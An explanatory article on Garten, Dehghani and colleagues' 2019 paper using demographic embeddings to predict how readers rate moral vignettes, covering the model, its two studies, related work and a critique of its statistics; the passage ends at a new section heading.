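# Morteza Dehghani's work on demographic embeddings in language understanding

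## Why the reader matters to the meaning of a text

*Incorporating Demographic Embeddings into Language Understanding* is a 2019 paper in *Cognitive Science* about why people respond differently to the same text, and how a computer model can predict their responses from traits such as age and political ideology. Its authors are Justin Garten, Brendan Kennedy, Joe Hoover, Kenji Sagae and Morteza Dehghani. The work is in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, but its test material comes from moral psychology.

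Dehghani, the corresponding author, is a professor of psychology and computer science at the University of Southern California. His USC Dornsife profile, *Morteza Dehghani*, lists a doctorate in computer science followed by postdoctoral work in psychology. Garten, Kennedy and Hoover worked with him in the university's Computational Social Science Laboratory, and Sagae worked in the linguistics department at the University of California, Davis. The same five presented an earlier version, *Language in Context* (2018), at the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society.

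### Embeddings and averaged labels

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a sentence or a person, so that similar items lie close together. Programs learn word embeddings from large collections of text. In one common method, the skip-gram model, the program adjusts each word's numbers to predict the words around it, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and equals 1 when both point the same way. Hovy (2018), in *The Social and the Neural Network*, trained embeddings on online reviews and found "fantastic", "amazing" and "perfect" among the nearest neighbours of "great".

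The practical benefit is that a program can handle words that were missing from its training examples. If those examples showed that "boring" and "tiresome" signal a bad review, and "tedious" lies near both, the program can infer that "tedious" probably signals one too. Garten and his co-authors hoped a model could handle unfamiliar kinds of readers in the same way, by treating them like similar readers in its training data.

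Most language models of the 2010s did not account for the reader. Researchers trained word embeddings on text pooled from many writers, which gave each word one list of numbers for everybody. For tasks such as detecting sentiment, they also needed labels from annotators, readers whose judgments serve as training data. Several annotators typically judged each text, and the researchers kept the average or the majority answer. If ten people rate how offensive a joke is on a scale from 1 to 5, and five answer 1 while the other five answer 5, the average is 3, even though nobody gave that rating.

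Hovy's 2018 paper treats this neglect of people as a side effect of the success of statistical models. These models overtook hand-written linguistic rules in the 1990s, and researchers then drifted towards the problems the models could solve. Garten and colleagues are more forgiving, and put the focus on statistical regularity down to limits of data, computing power and method. They also warn that a researcher who treats every interaction as new loses the patterns that make language possible.

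### The argument

Meaning depends on context. For example, nobody can tell what "this goes here" means without knowing who is pointing at what. Linguists call words like "this" and "here" deictics. Deictics and sarcasm are easy cases of this dependence. Framing and persuasion are subtler, because even clear words can affect people differently.

Garten and colleagues also count the participants as part of the context. They hold that what language means to someone comes from that person's earlier experience of language and of the world. They cite experiments in which the number of distinct contexts where a word occurs is a better predictor of how well people recognise it than the word's overall frequency. This evidence is fairly indirect because it concerns differences between words, and Garten and colleagues have to infer from it that people with different histories will also differ from one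 another.

More direct evidence comes from brain recordings. Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues (2009), in *Right or Wrong?*, asked 43 Dutch men to read survey statements one word at a time. Twenty-one belonged to a strict Christian party; the other 22 were not religious and voted for parties with opposing programmes. For example, some read "I think euthanasia is an acceptable course of action", and others read the same sentence with "unacceptable". Within 200 to 250 milliseconds of the critical word appearing, the brain's electrical response differed depending on whether the word clashed with the reader's values or fitted them. Both groups showed this pattern, but for opposite statements. The difference disappeared when the researchers put the critical word before the topic.

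The pattern included a small N400, a dip in the signal about 400 milliseconds after a word. The dip is deeper when the word is hard to fit into its context. Readers' values therefore seem to affect how they process a sentence as they read it, not only how they judge it at the end. However, the design made such an effect easy to find, because Van Berkum and colleagues chose groups that were likely to disagree and analysed only the strong answers that matched each group's usual view. The result also doesn't show whether the two groups understood the statement differently or simply expected different words.

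If two people can read the same sentence differently without either being mistaken, averaging their labels discards information. Garten and colleagues propose treating annotations as "records of human responses under particular circumstances" instead of as correct answers to a problem. Some disagreement is still noise that a theory of meaning should not have to explain, such as when annotators get bored and click at random. A model needs to distinguish this noise from real differences in interpretation. One way is to check whether the disagreement correlates with something known about the annotators, such as age or religion, since random clicking would not.

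Dehghani and his colleagues call demographics an "obviously incomplete" description of a person, but use them mainly because they are easy to collect. A survey can record age, gender, religiosity and political ideology in a minute, while nobody can collect a life history. A simple list of traits is also limited because the trait that matters changes with the situation. Region predicts whether an American says "crawfish" or "crawdad", but age is a far better predictor of whether someone says "hook up" or "Netflix and chill". Two people can therefore be similar for one purpose and different for another, so no single measure of similarity works for both. Dehghani and his colleagues address this with demographic embeddings, which are embeddings of a person that a small neural network computes from traits and fits to one domain.

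Someone could accept most of this and still object to the word "meaning". On a common view in the philosophy of language, the euthanasia statement means the same thing to both groups of Dutch men, who disagree only about whether it is true. Garten and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover both what a reader takes from a text and how the reader reacts to it. They went on to measure reactions, using ratings of moral wrongness and emotional response. Their case for modelling the reader requires only the weaker claim that the text alone is not enough to predict the response.

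### Who speaks and who reads

The "crawfish" and "Netflix and chill" examples are about speakers' word choices, which may be one reason people sometimes summarise the paper as being about who is speaking. But whether a language model should account for who produced a text is a separate question from whether it should account for who is reading it.

There is strong evidence that who is speaking affects how human listeners interpret words. Wu and Cai (2026), in *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, review decades of experiments, including a set on words that mean different things in Britain and America. "Bonnet", for example, usually means part of a car in British English and a hat in American English. Cai, Gilbert and colleagues (2017), in *Accent modulates access to word meaning*, played such words to British participants and asked for the first related word that came to mind. Participants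 were more likely to give a word related to the American meaning when the voice had an American accent. The researchers then blended British and American recordings to make words with a neutral accent, and mixed these with accented words. Listeners interpreted the neutral words much as they did the accented ones around them. Apparently they had inferred where the speaker came from and used that to interpret everything the speaker said, instead of reacting to the sound of each word.

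Wu and Cai describe the process as a probability calculation:

$$p(\text{meaning} \mid \text{word}, \text{speaker}) \propto p(\text{word} \mid \text{meaning}, \text{speaker}) \times p(\text{meaning} \mid \text{speaker})$$

The last term is how likely this speaker is to talk about the thing at all. Britons and Americans probably mention hats and car parts about equally often, so it hardly matters here. The middle term matters much more, because a Briton who means the car part is likely to say "bonnet", whereas an American would say "hood".

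The formula includes the speaker but not the listener, although its probabilities are the listener's estimates, based on the speech they have heard. Someone who has never come across British English has no reason to think of a car, whatever the speaker's accent. Two listeners can therefore understand the same word from the same voice differently, even in an account that centres on the speaker.

Before 2019, researchers who added demographics to language models mostly used the traits of the author. Bamman, Dyer and Smith (2014), in *Distributed Representations of Geographically Situated Language*, trained word embeddings on 93 million tweets and gave every word a general list of numbers plus a separate adjustment for each US state. "Wicked" was close to "evil" in Kansas, but its nearest neighbour in Massachusetts, where people say "wicked smart", was "super". The adjustments also reflected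 local knowledge. "Seattle" was the 188th closest term to "city" in a model that ignored geography, but the sixth closest with the adjustment for Washington State.

Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, applied demographic information to practical tasks using customer reviews from five countries. He trained separate embeddings and classifiers for men and women, and for people under 35 and over 45, and compared them with pooled versions. The gains were small. Gender-specific models raised the average sentiment detection score from 61.92 to 62.16 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100, though scores fell slightly in the French and British data. Topic detection improved by about half a point. A later study co-written by Hovy casts doubt on whether such gains carry over to newer systems. Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2023), in *Can Demographic Factors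 Improve Text Classification?*, adapted Transformer models, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, to age and gender. Performance rose substantially in four languages, but after controlling for other factors, chiefly the texts' subject area and how well the model handled each language, the researchers concluded that the improvement had not come from demographic knowledge.

A third project falls between the two sides. In *Demographic-Aware Word Associations*, Garimella, Banea and Mihalcea built their model from the gender and location of writers but tested it on people responding to words. They gave about 300 words to respondents in India and the United States and asked for the first word that came to mind. Respondents in India associated "health" more strongly with "wealth", and those in the United States with "sick". For "bath", men mostly answered "water", American women "bubble"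 and Indian women "soap". A simple voting rule could identify the country from a person's whole set of answers 94 per cent of the time, but the gender only 56 per cent, little better than chance. Here too, a trait that matters in one comparison can be nearly useless in another. *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* (2020) later used the same associations, with age added, to test embeddings that combine several traits of an author.

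Garten and colleagues cite all three earlier projects and say that their own model differs by predicting how different individuals respond to a piece of language, rather than what its source intended. Everyone in their experiments reads from the same pool of short texts, and the model receives personal details about the reader but no information about the writer. They leave the relationship between speaker and listener to future work, although their opening argument also counts it as part of context.

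### Moral judgment as the test

To test the idea, they needed a domain where readers disagree and the disagreement has some connection with demographics. They chose moral judgment and used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory associated mainly with Jonathan Haidt. The theory sorts moral concerns into five domains and pairs each concern with its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. For example, a runner who takes a shortcut to win a marathon violates fairness. Sanctity, perhaps the least obvious of the five, covers acts that strike people as degrading or unclean even when nobody gets hurt.

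Psychologists use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to measure how much weight a person gives to each foundation. The version that Garten and colleagues used has 32 questions. People rate how much various considerations matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong, and how much they agree with various moral statements. Earlier research with the theory had found that American liberals and conservatives respond differently to a wide range of moral concerns, so the team had good reason to expect that a reader's traits would help.

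Some evidence suggests that the foundations also matter during reading itself, before anyone asks for a judgment. *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing*, a study of brain responses to single words, found that moral words produced a stronger early response than neutral words, but only in participants more sensitive to the care foundation. The two groups did not differ in the same way for words about disgust, which suggests that the more sensitive participants were not just reacting more strongly to anything unpleasant.

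Moral judgment also had the practical advantage of a large existing dataset. Visitors to the website YourMorals.org had been filling in the questionnaire for years, and 133,237 of them had answered every question and supplied the demographic details needed for the study. Few other domains offer so many answers together with the respondents' traits. This makes moral judgment a favourable place to try the method, so a good result there would not show that demographics help as much with, say, film reviews, where the link between traits and opinions may be weaker and the data much thinner. Moral judgment was still a reasonable choice for a first test, because it would be hard to see where a reader's traits would help if they did not help to predict moral judgments.

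## How the model turns demographics into a position in moral space

Garten and colleagues used questionnaire answers from YourMorals.org to learn how people's traits relate to their moral views. They trained a small neural network to predict a person's answers from that person's traits. They describe the network as nested functions, in which a first layer computes f(x) from the traits x and a second layer computes the predictions, g(f(x)). After training, they discarded the second layer and kept f(x) as the person's embedding.

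### Coding the traits

A network takes numbers as input, but most of the traits are categories, so Garten and colleagues convert each categorical trait into a one-hot vector, a list with one position for every possible value. The person's value gets a 1 and every other position gets a 0. Gender has three values in their study (male, female and other), so a woman is (0, 1, 0). Political ideology has four values and religiosity has five. They join the three lists end to end, which gives 12 positions, and add age to complete the input x.

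One-hot coding puts any two different values equally far apart. Numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 would be simpler, but it would put "other" twice as far from "male" as "female" is. One-hot coding also discards order where it exists, so a highly religious person starts out as far from someone one level less religious as from someone with no religion, and the network has to learn the order from people's answers.

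### Training on moral questions

The first layer, called the hidden layer, has 20 units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Units of this kind are called rectified linear units. With the weights in a matrix W and the constants in a list b, the whole layer is

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; Wx + b)$$

The 20 resulting numbers feed 32 output layers, one for each question in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Each output layer combines the same 20 numbers, using its own weights, into a predicted answer. Training adjusts all the weights to shrink the gap between the predicted and actual answers. The team held back a random 20 per cent of the 133,237 respondents to decide when to stop training, which usually took 50 to 100 passes through the data. They tried hidden layers with 2 to 50 units and chose 20.

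The hidden layer's twenty numbers are more than the input contains if age is entered as a single number, so the layer's purpose isn't to compress the traits. Garten and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers let it capture interactions, where the effect of one trait depends on another. They also wanted so much data because of these interactions. Gender, ideology and religiosity alone allow 60 combinations, and the team recruited only 950 people for its own experiment.

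The mean squared error over the 32 questions was 1.571. Answers in Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) run from 0 to 5, and the square root of 1.571 is about 1.25, so a typical prediction missed by about one and a quarter points. Two of the questions, including one on whether being good at maths matters to right and wrong, only check whether people are paying attention. Even if the network predicted those two perfectly, the typical miss on the other 30 would rise only to about 1.3 points.

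It is hard to say whether an error of 1.25 points is good, because Garten and colleagues do not report the natural baseline, which is the error from always guessing the average answer to each question. If people spread their answers evenly over the six options, the baseline's mean squared error would be 2.92, compared with the model's 1.571. Real answers bunch together, so the baseline error is probably lower, and the traits may have contributed much less than that gap suggests.

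The respondents were also an unusual group. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) describes 157,804 American visitors to the same website, most of whom had found it through publicity about psychological research or a search engine. Of these, 61.5 per cent called themselves liberal and 13.5 per cent conservative. If the training data had a similar mix, it contained four or five liberals for every conservative, and the network could reduce its average error more by fitting liberals well. The data would still have included about 18,000 conservatives, plenty for learning broad patterns. Rarer combinations, such as elderly and highly religious liberals, are a bigger worry.

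### From predictions to embeddings

After training, Garten and colleagues discard g and keep f, which converts any person's traits into 20 numbers, called that person's demographic embedding. But g has shaped the embedding. All 32 predictions depend on the same 20 numbers, so two people with identical embeddings must receive identical predictions. The network can therefore reduce its error by giving similar numbers to people who answer alike and different numbers to people who don't.

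The embedding describes a set of traits, not an individual, so two non-religious liberal women of 30 get the same 20 numbers however much they disagree. The categories are also coarse. The model has only four political options, while Iyer and colleagues list ten on the website, from "very liberal" to "very conservative" plus "libertarian" and others.

The training resembles the skip-gram method for word embeddings, with moral questions in place of neighbouring words. A network trained on other questions, such as ones about viewing habits, would give the same people different embeddings.

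Word embeddings form a table with one row per word, so a word that never appeared in training has no row. The demographic model instead has weights for each trait value and adds them together for each person, which lets it handle new combinations of traits. If nobody in the training data was a 58-year-old, highly religious, liberal man, the network can still compute an embedding for one, because it learned weights from the many men, liberals, highly religious people and people of about that age in the data. Garten and colleagues say it can do so even when some of a person's details are missing.

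The network can compute an embedding for a combination of traits absent from its training data, but that embedding may be inaccurate. If religious liberals differ from everyone else in a way that neither religious people nor liberals do in general, training cannot capture the difference without examples of religious liberals. A missing trait value is a worse problem than a missing combination. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, another study that recruited people through YourMorals.org, records gender only as female or male. If the data for the embeddings had the same two codes, training never adjusted the weights for "other", and the model had no basis for placing people in that category.

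### Three people in moral space

Garten and colleagues illustrate the result with three people: a religious conservative aged 30, a nonreligious liberal aged 30, and a nonreligious liberal aged 60. On raw traits, the conservative is closer to the younger liberal, because they are the same age.

In the embedding space the order reverses, and the young conservative is closer to the older liberal (cosine similarity 0.9796) than to the young liberal (0.9757). Garten and colleagues find this intuitive, since an older liberal is likely to be slightly more conservative than a young one. They would not expect the same reversal on questions about media consumption, because two thirty-year-olds probably have similar habits whatever their politics.

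The difference is tiny, as the similarities correspond to angles of about 11.6 and 12.7 degrees. High similarities are also easy to get in this space, because rectified units never produce negative numbers, so no two embeddings can be more than 90 degrees apart. Garten and colleagues give the figures for a single trained network. Different random starting weights would produce somewhat different figures, and they don't report whether the reversal would still appear.

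Later research on age supports the direction of the effect. On the questionnaire, liberals score much lower than conservatives on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, used a revised version with about 830 Americans and 1,659 Britons, and found that concern for all three rose with age in both countries. They also cite an earlier analysis of 492,298 people who took the original version, which the embeddings are based on. Its correlations between age and these concerns were only 0.04 to 0.07, which fits a very small reversal. However, these figures cover people of all political views. Older people may score higher partly because more of them are conservative, so the figures don't show whether older liberals differ from younger ones.

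### Does the reversal need a non-linear model?

Garten and colleagues chose a neural network partly because they believed that only a non-linear model could reorder people in this way. They write that linear maps "can only preserve or reverse order", which is true when a single number describes each person. If the only input is age, multiplying it by a constant and adding another constant either preserves or reverses the order of people. With several traits, a linear map can produce other orders because it can give each trait a different weight.

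A small calculation with the same three people shows this. Code age as 0 for 30 and 1 for 60, and code religious and conservative as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then compute a linear score:

$$s = \text{religious} + \text{conservative} + 0.5 \times \text{age}$$

| Person | Age | Religious | Conservative | Distance from young conservative on raw traits | Score | Distance from young conservative on score |
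|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young conservative | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Young liberal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| Older liberal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The young liberal is closer on raw traits but the older liberal is closer on the score, so a linear map has reversed the order. The older liberal comes out closer on the score with any age weight between 0 and 4, including the 0.5 used here. This happens because every difference in raw traits adds to the distance, while on the score being older moves a person in the same direction as religion and conservatism, which cancels part of the gap those two traits create.

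Linear methods that reorder distances are common in machine learning, where they belong to a field called metric learning. de Vazelhes, Carey and colleagues (2019), in *metric-learn*, present a software package of such methods. Each one learns a matrix L and measures the distance between two points after applying it:

$$D_L(x, x') = \sqrt{(Lx - Lx')^{\top}(Lx - Lx')}$$

Some of these methods learn from triplets of points and look for an L that puts the first point closer to the second than to the third. In the calculation above, L is the single row (0.5, 1, 1).

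The paper's opening argument for non-linearity has the same gap. Its example is a 20-year-old from California, a 60-year-old from Kansas and a 25-year-old from Ohio. The Kansan comes between the other two by region, but the Ohioan does by age. A linear map can produce the age order by keeping age and giving region a weight of zero.

Non-linearity is needed for interactions. In the linear score, being 60 instead of 30 adds 0.5 for everybody. Suppose that age in fact shifts liberals' moral views but leaves conservatives' alone. No choice of weights can express this, because a linear score has only one weight for age. A single rectified unit can do it by computing

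$$\max(0,\; \text{age} - \text{conservative})$$

This equals 1 for an older liberal and 0 for everyone else. A linear model could do the same if a researcher added an input for "older and liberal", but the researcher would have to guess which combinations matter. The network can learn them by itself, given enough data, which is a good reason to prefer it.

The reversal is weak evidence about what the trained network learned, since a model with no interactions could also produce it. A direct test would be to train a second network without the rectification and compare the two networks' errors. Garten and colleagues report no such test and leave the structure of the space to future work.

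### Separate word meanings for different people

The demographic embedding represents only the reader. A separate model turns each text into numbers that are the same for every reader, and a final model combines these numbers with the embedding to predict the reader's response. Garten and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes language "can be represented in the abstract" and then filtered through individual differences. They leave open the alternative of learning word meanings separately for different people, in what they call "personalized semantic spaces".

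Charles Welch and three colleagues at the University of Michigan built something similar in *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings*, though they used the traits of the people who wrote the text. They searched Reddit comments for phrases such as "I am a" and collected the age, gender, location or religion of about 62,000 users. They then compared two ways of adding these traits to word embeddings.

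The simpler way learns one list of numbers for each word and one for each trait value, such as "female" or "Canada", and adds them up, much as the moral network adds together its weights for a person's traits. This limits what it can capture about words, because an author's traits shift every word by the same amount in the same direction, leaving the distance between "health" and "insurance" unchanged. The second way learns a separate adjustment to every word for every trait value, so "health" can move towards "insurance" for one group and away from it for another.

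Only the separate adjustments helped the language model predict users' text. Welch and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Ordinary embeddings scored 116.0 and the simple sums 116.7, while separate adjustments for all four traits scored 107.7. A larger model with ordinary embeddings scored 115.8, so the improvement did not come from size alone.

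The adjusted embeddings also show how the model's word associations differed by age and gender. For users over 30, the neighbours of "health" included "care", "reform" and "insurance". For younger users, they included "regen" and "mana", both video game terms. For men, "blush" was close to "smile" and "chortle", while for women it was close to "eyeshadow" and "bronzer".

Welch and colleagues also compared demographic embeddings with embeddings trained on each user's own text, for 100 users who had written an average of 3.2 million words and punctuation marks each. The individual embeddings reached a perplexity of 61.69, against 61.80 for the demographic embeddings and 63.94 for ordinary ones (lower is better). Knowing someone's demographic groups was about as useful as having a great deal of that person's writing, though the comparison slightly favours the groups because the demographic embeddings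 had more text to learn from.

This approach needs far more data than the one Dehghani and his colleagues chose. With about 503,000 words, 20 lists per word and 100 numbers per list, it involves about a billion numbers, whereas the function f has only a few hundred. It is also trained on what people write, which is an uncertain guide to how they read. For example, a young man who mostly types "health" while discussing games still knows what a doctor means by it. To learn a reader's word meanings directly, researchers would need records of many different people's responses to the same words, which are much scarcer than Reddit comments.

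## What the two studies of moral judgment found

Garten and colleagues tested their demographic embeddings on people's ratings of short moral stories. In their first study, they trained the model on data from every kind of reader. In the second, they left a whole group of readers, such as conservatives, out of the training data and tried to predict that group's ratings from everyone else's.

### The stories and the ratings

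The stories are moral vignettes, one-sentence descriptions of someone violating a single moral foundation. The marathon example comes from one that begins "You see a runner taking a shortcut on the course during the marathon". The vignettes come from an existing collection. Its creators had about 30 people judge each candidate vignette and kept it only if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on which foundation it involved.

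Garten and colleagues used 40 stories from this collection: the five with the most agreement for each foundation, ten with no moral content, and five that combined a severe violation with a lot of disagreement. Agreement here means agreement on the type of violation, so people who all see the marathon shortcut as cheating can still differ over how bad it is.

The team recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an American website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person judged ten vignettes chosen at random, giving 9,500 evaluations, about 240 per vignette. Participants said which foundation, if any, the vignette involved, and rated how morally wrong the action was and how strong their emotional response was. The two studies predict these two ratings.

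Participants also reported the four traits that the embeddings are based on. The team asked for religious affiliation as well but left it out of the models because 85 per cent of the responses were Christian and the free-text answers were hard to sort into categories.

### Predicting a rating

InferSent, a program trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, first converts each vignette into a sentence embedding of 256 numbers. Garten and colleagues also tried embeddings of 4,096 numbers, which made almost no difference.

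A linear regression then combines the text with whatever information the model has about the reader:

$$\hat{y} = a + u \cdot t + v \cdot d$$

Here ŷ is the predicted rating, t is the list of numbers for the text and d is the list for the reader. Training chooses the constant a and the weights u and v. With so many weights and only 40 texts, an ordinary regression could fit accidents of the training data, so the team used a version called elastic net, which penalises large weights. It minimises

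$$\sum (y - \hat{y})^2 + \lambda_1 \sum |w| + \lambda_2 \sum w^2$$

where w runs over all the weights in u and v. The first penalty pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero, and the second shrinks the rest. More powerful models were available, but the team wanted to compare kinds of input, not to get the best possible predictions.

They measured success by R², the share of the variation in responses that the predictions explain:

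$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

The denominator is the squared error from always guessing the average rating, ȳ. A model with the same error scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. Because the errors are squared, an R² of 0.127 means the typical error is only about 7 per cent smaller than the error from guessing the average, not 12.7 per cent smaller.

The team calculated R² by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. They repeated this ten times with different divisions and averaged the resulting 100 values of R² for each kind of input.

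### Study 1: every group in the training data

The first study compares four kinds of input: the text alone, the text plus raw traits, the text plus a demographic cluster, and the text plus demographic embeddings. For the clusters, the team grouped participants with similar traits and gave the model each participant's group instead of the traits themselves. This tested whether the embeddings help only by smoothing out noise in the traits, since clusters also smooth out noise but contain nothing from the moral questionnaire. The team tried two to ten clusters, and two worked best.

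| Rating and foundation | Text alone | Text + raw traits | Text + clusters | Text + embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional response, authority | 0.018 | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.127 |
| Wrongness, authority | 0.059 | 0.141 | 0.102 | 0.144 |
| Wrongness, fairness | 0.222 | 0.245 | 0.233 | 0.247 |
| Wrongness, care | 0.051 | 0.084 | 0.050 | 0.085 |

Raw traits improved the predictions for all five foundations, adding between 0.02 and 0.10 to R². For the non-moral stories, R² stayed near 0.01 whatever the input, because most people rated them as not wrong at all, which left almost no variation to predict. When the team removed political ideology, the scores fell slightly but the pattern stayed the same. Other traits were therefore useful too, although religiosity may carry some of the same information as ideology.

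The largest gains were for authority. Earlier research had found wider political gaps over sanctity, and Garten and colleagues don't know whether their result reflects a change in American attitudes by 2018 or a quirk of their data.

Clusters did worse than raw traits, probably because two groups are too few to describe 950 people. The paper says every way of adding demographics significantly improved on text alone, but its figures for care show no improvement from clusters.

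Embeddings did only slightly better than raw traits, and the difference in R² was never more than 0.007. The team concluded that with 50 examples per case "the additional complexity would not justify the use of embeddings". They had expected a small difference, because a regression with plenty of ratings can learn the effects of the traits directly. The result slightly weakens the argument that a neural network is needed to capture interactions between traits. Either the interactions matter little for these ratings or the embeddings failed to capture the ones that do.

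The scores for text alone were probably low because vignettes about the same foundation had similar average ratings, while individual people's ratings varied a lot. Garten and colleagues point out that the vignettes' creators avoided repeating similar words, which limits how much a model can learn from vocabulary. However, the training data almost certainly included all 40 vignettes every time, each with around 200 ratings. A linear function of 256 numbers can match nearly any set of 40 averages, so the model could come close to each vignette's average rating even if no two vignettes shared a word.

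This also means the model never had to predict responses to a new story. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise researchers to decide what will be new when a model is in use and to keep it out of the training data. A system for understanding language will constantly have to process new texts. Study 1 tests whether demographics help to predict another rating of a story already in the training data, which is an easier task.

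### Study 2: a group missing from the training data

Real surveys often have few or no respondents from some groups, and the team expected embeddings to be useful in these cases. In the second study they removed everyone with a particular trait, trained on the remaining participants and tested only on those they had removed. They did this for single traits, with age divided into three bands, and then for pairs of traits, such as conservative and highly religious. They report 13 single groups and 84 pairs, although the categories they list would give 15 and 83.

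| Wrongness ratings | Text + raw traits | Text + embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.077 | 0.124 |
| Care | 0.063 | 0.070 |
| Fairness | 0.122 | 0.204 |
| Loyalty | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Sanctity | 0.072 | 0.105 |

The embeddings did better for every foundation except care, where the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). For emotional response, the pattern was the same but the gains were smaller. Fairness rose from 0.086 to 0.127, for example, while care fell from 0.042 to 0.040. Garten and colleagues considered whether care varies less between groups, as some theorists expect, but noted that fairness should then have shown the same result.

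To see why the embeddings helped, suppose the training data includes no conservatives. The raw-trait model's input for "conservative" is then always 0 during training, so the model cannot learn a weight for it. The team set such unseen values to zero because random values did far worse. The model therefore treats a conservative as someone with no ideology, although everyone in the training data had one.

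The embedding model doesn't have this problem because only its regression was trained without conservatives. The network that computes the embeddings had already trained on the questionnaire answers of many thousands of them. It places conservatives near other people with similar moral views, so the regression can apply what it learned from those people's vignette ratings.

This is a legitimate advantage, and using outside data was one of the paper's aims. But the comparison does not separate the benefit of the outside data from that of the embedding method. The team did not test a simpler model with the same data, such as one that adds each group's average questionnaire scores to the raw traits, and it might have done as well.

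Study 2 also has no text-only model, so it is unclear whether the embeddings predict better than a model that ignores the reader. In Study 1, text alone explained 0.222 of the variation in wrongness ratings for fairness and 0.108 for loyalty. The embeddings in Study 2 scored 0.204 and 0.108. This comparison is rough because the test groups differed, but the two largest gains in Study 2 may have come mostly from raw traits making the predictions worse. The evidence for the embeddings is stronger for authority, where they scored 0.124, compared with 0.059 for text alone in Study 1.

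### Overstated certainty

Many of the p-values in the two studies are extremely small, including some below 0.0001 for differences in R² of less than 0.01 between embeddings and raw traits. The p-values come from permutation tests, in which the team pooled the R² values of two models, shuffled them into two new sets 10,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled sets differed by more than the real ones.

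Such a test assumes that the 100 values from each model are independent. They aren't, because all of them come from the same 950 people, and any two rounds of training within a repetition share most of their data. Running another hundred rounds would make the p-values smaller without adding any participants. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) shows that repeated splitting makes a score more precise, but only up to a limit set by the size of the dataset.

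A common correction gives a sense of the scale. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) uses it to replace the usual variance of an average, σ²/J, with

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

where J is the number of scores. With 100 scores and a test set one-ninth the size of the training set, the standard error becomes about three and a half times as large. For emotional response to authority vignettes, the embedding model's standard error would rise from 0.003 to about 0.011. The gain of 0.10 from adding demographics is still far larger than that, but the 0.007 between embeddings and raw traits is not.

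This is only an approximation. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* proves that no formula based on the cross-validation errors alone can estimate this variance without bias for every kind of data. Comparing two models on identical splits would cancel some of the noise and might detect a smaller difference, but it can still mislead when the models are very similar. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2025) proves this for the lasso, a regression that uses only the first of elastic net's two penalties. Two lasso models with slightly different penalties can each have a reliable score while the usual confidence interval for the difference between them is far too narrow.

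The test scores in Study 2 also overlap. Each participant can belong to several of the removed groups, so the same ratings count towards several scores. A liberal woman, for example, is counted among women, liberals and liberal women. The gains are larger than in Study 1, and the direction of the results is probably right for most foundations, but the overlap makes the p-values too small here too.

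Even the best model in either study leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Some of this is probably noise, since people may answer differently if asked again. The team did not ask anyone to rate the same vignette twice, so it is unclear how much of the rest a fuller description of the reader would explain. The results come from one American platform and may not carry over to other populations.

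### Harsher readers and different readings

The form of the regression limits what either study can reveal about interpretation. For two readers with traits d₁ and d₂ who rate the same vignette, the text cancels out of the difference between their predicted ratings:

$$\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_2 = v \cdot (d_1 - d_2)$$

If a fitted model predicts that one reader will rate the marathon shortcut half a point more harshly than another, it predicts the same half-point gap for every other vignette. The gap could vary between vignettes only if the model included terms that combine the text with the reader, and Garten and colleagues list none in their accepted manuscript. They also don't say whether they fitted a separate regression for each foundation. If they did, the gap could differ between authority and fairness, but it would still be the same for every vignette about authority.

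The model can therefore capture who judges more harshly, but not who reads a particular story differently. It would miss, for example, the result of the Dutch experiment by Van Berkum and colleagues, in which strict Christians reacted to "acceptable" in statements about euthanasia and non-religious voters reacted to "unacceptable". If a clash with the reader's values counts as 1 and a fit as 0, each group and each statement averages 0.5, so the best additive model predicts 0.5 for everyone and explains none of the variation.

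The restriction may not have reduced accuracy much with these vignettes. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale showed British and American respondents pairs of moral vignettes and asked which violation was worse. People at opposite political extremes ranked the violations in much the same order. Choosing the worse of two violations doesn't show how harshly someone judges overall, so demographics could still help predict ratings. If most groups rank the vignettes alike and differ mainly in how harshly they judge, a constant gap between readers is a reasonable approximation.

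But then the vignettes are poorly suited to finding different readings of the same text. When Blumenau and Lauderdale used questionnaire items instead of vignettes, the political groups agreed much less. Since the embeddings come from questionnaire answers, they may partly reflect how people describe their moral principles, which can differ from how they judge a specific act, such as a runner cheating.

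## From demographic groups to individual people: later tests

Garten and colleagues concluded that annotators are not interchangeable, so a model trained on some people's labels may be wrong about everyone else. Later studies largely agree, but several find that knowing a few of a person's traits barely helps predict how that person will differ. Many of these studies build annotator models, which predict the label a particular person would give instead of the majority label. These models can use the person's traits, an identity number or labels the person has already provided, and their accuracy depends heavily on which of these they use.

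### Learning a person from a few labels

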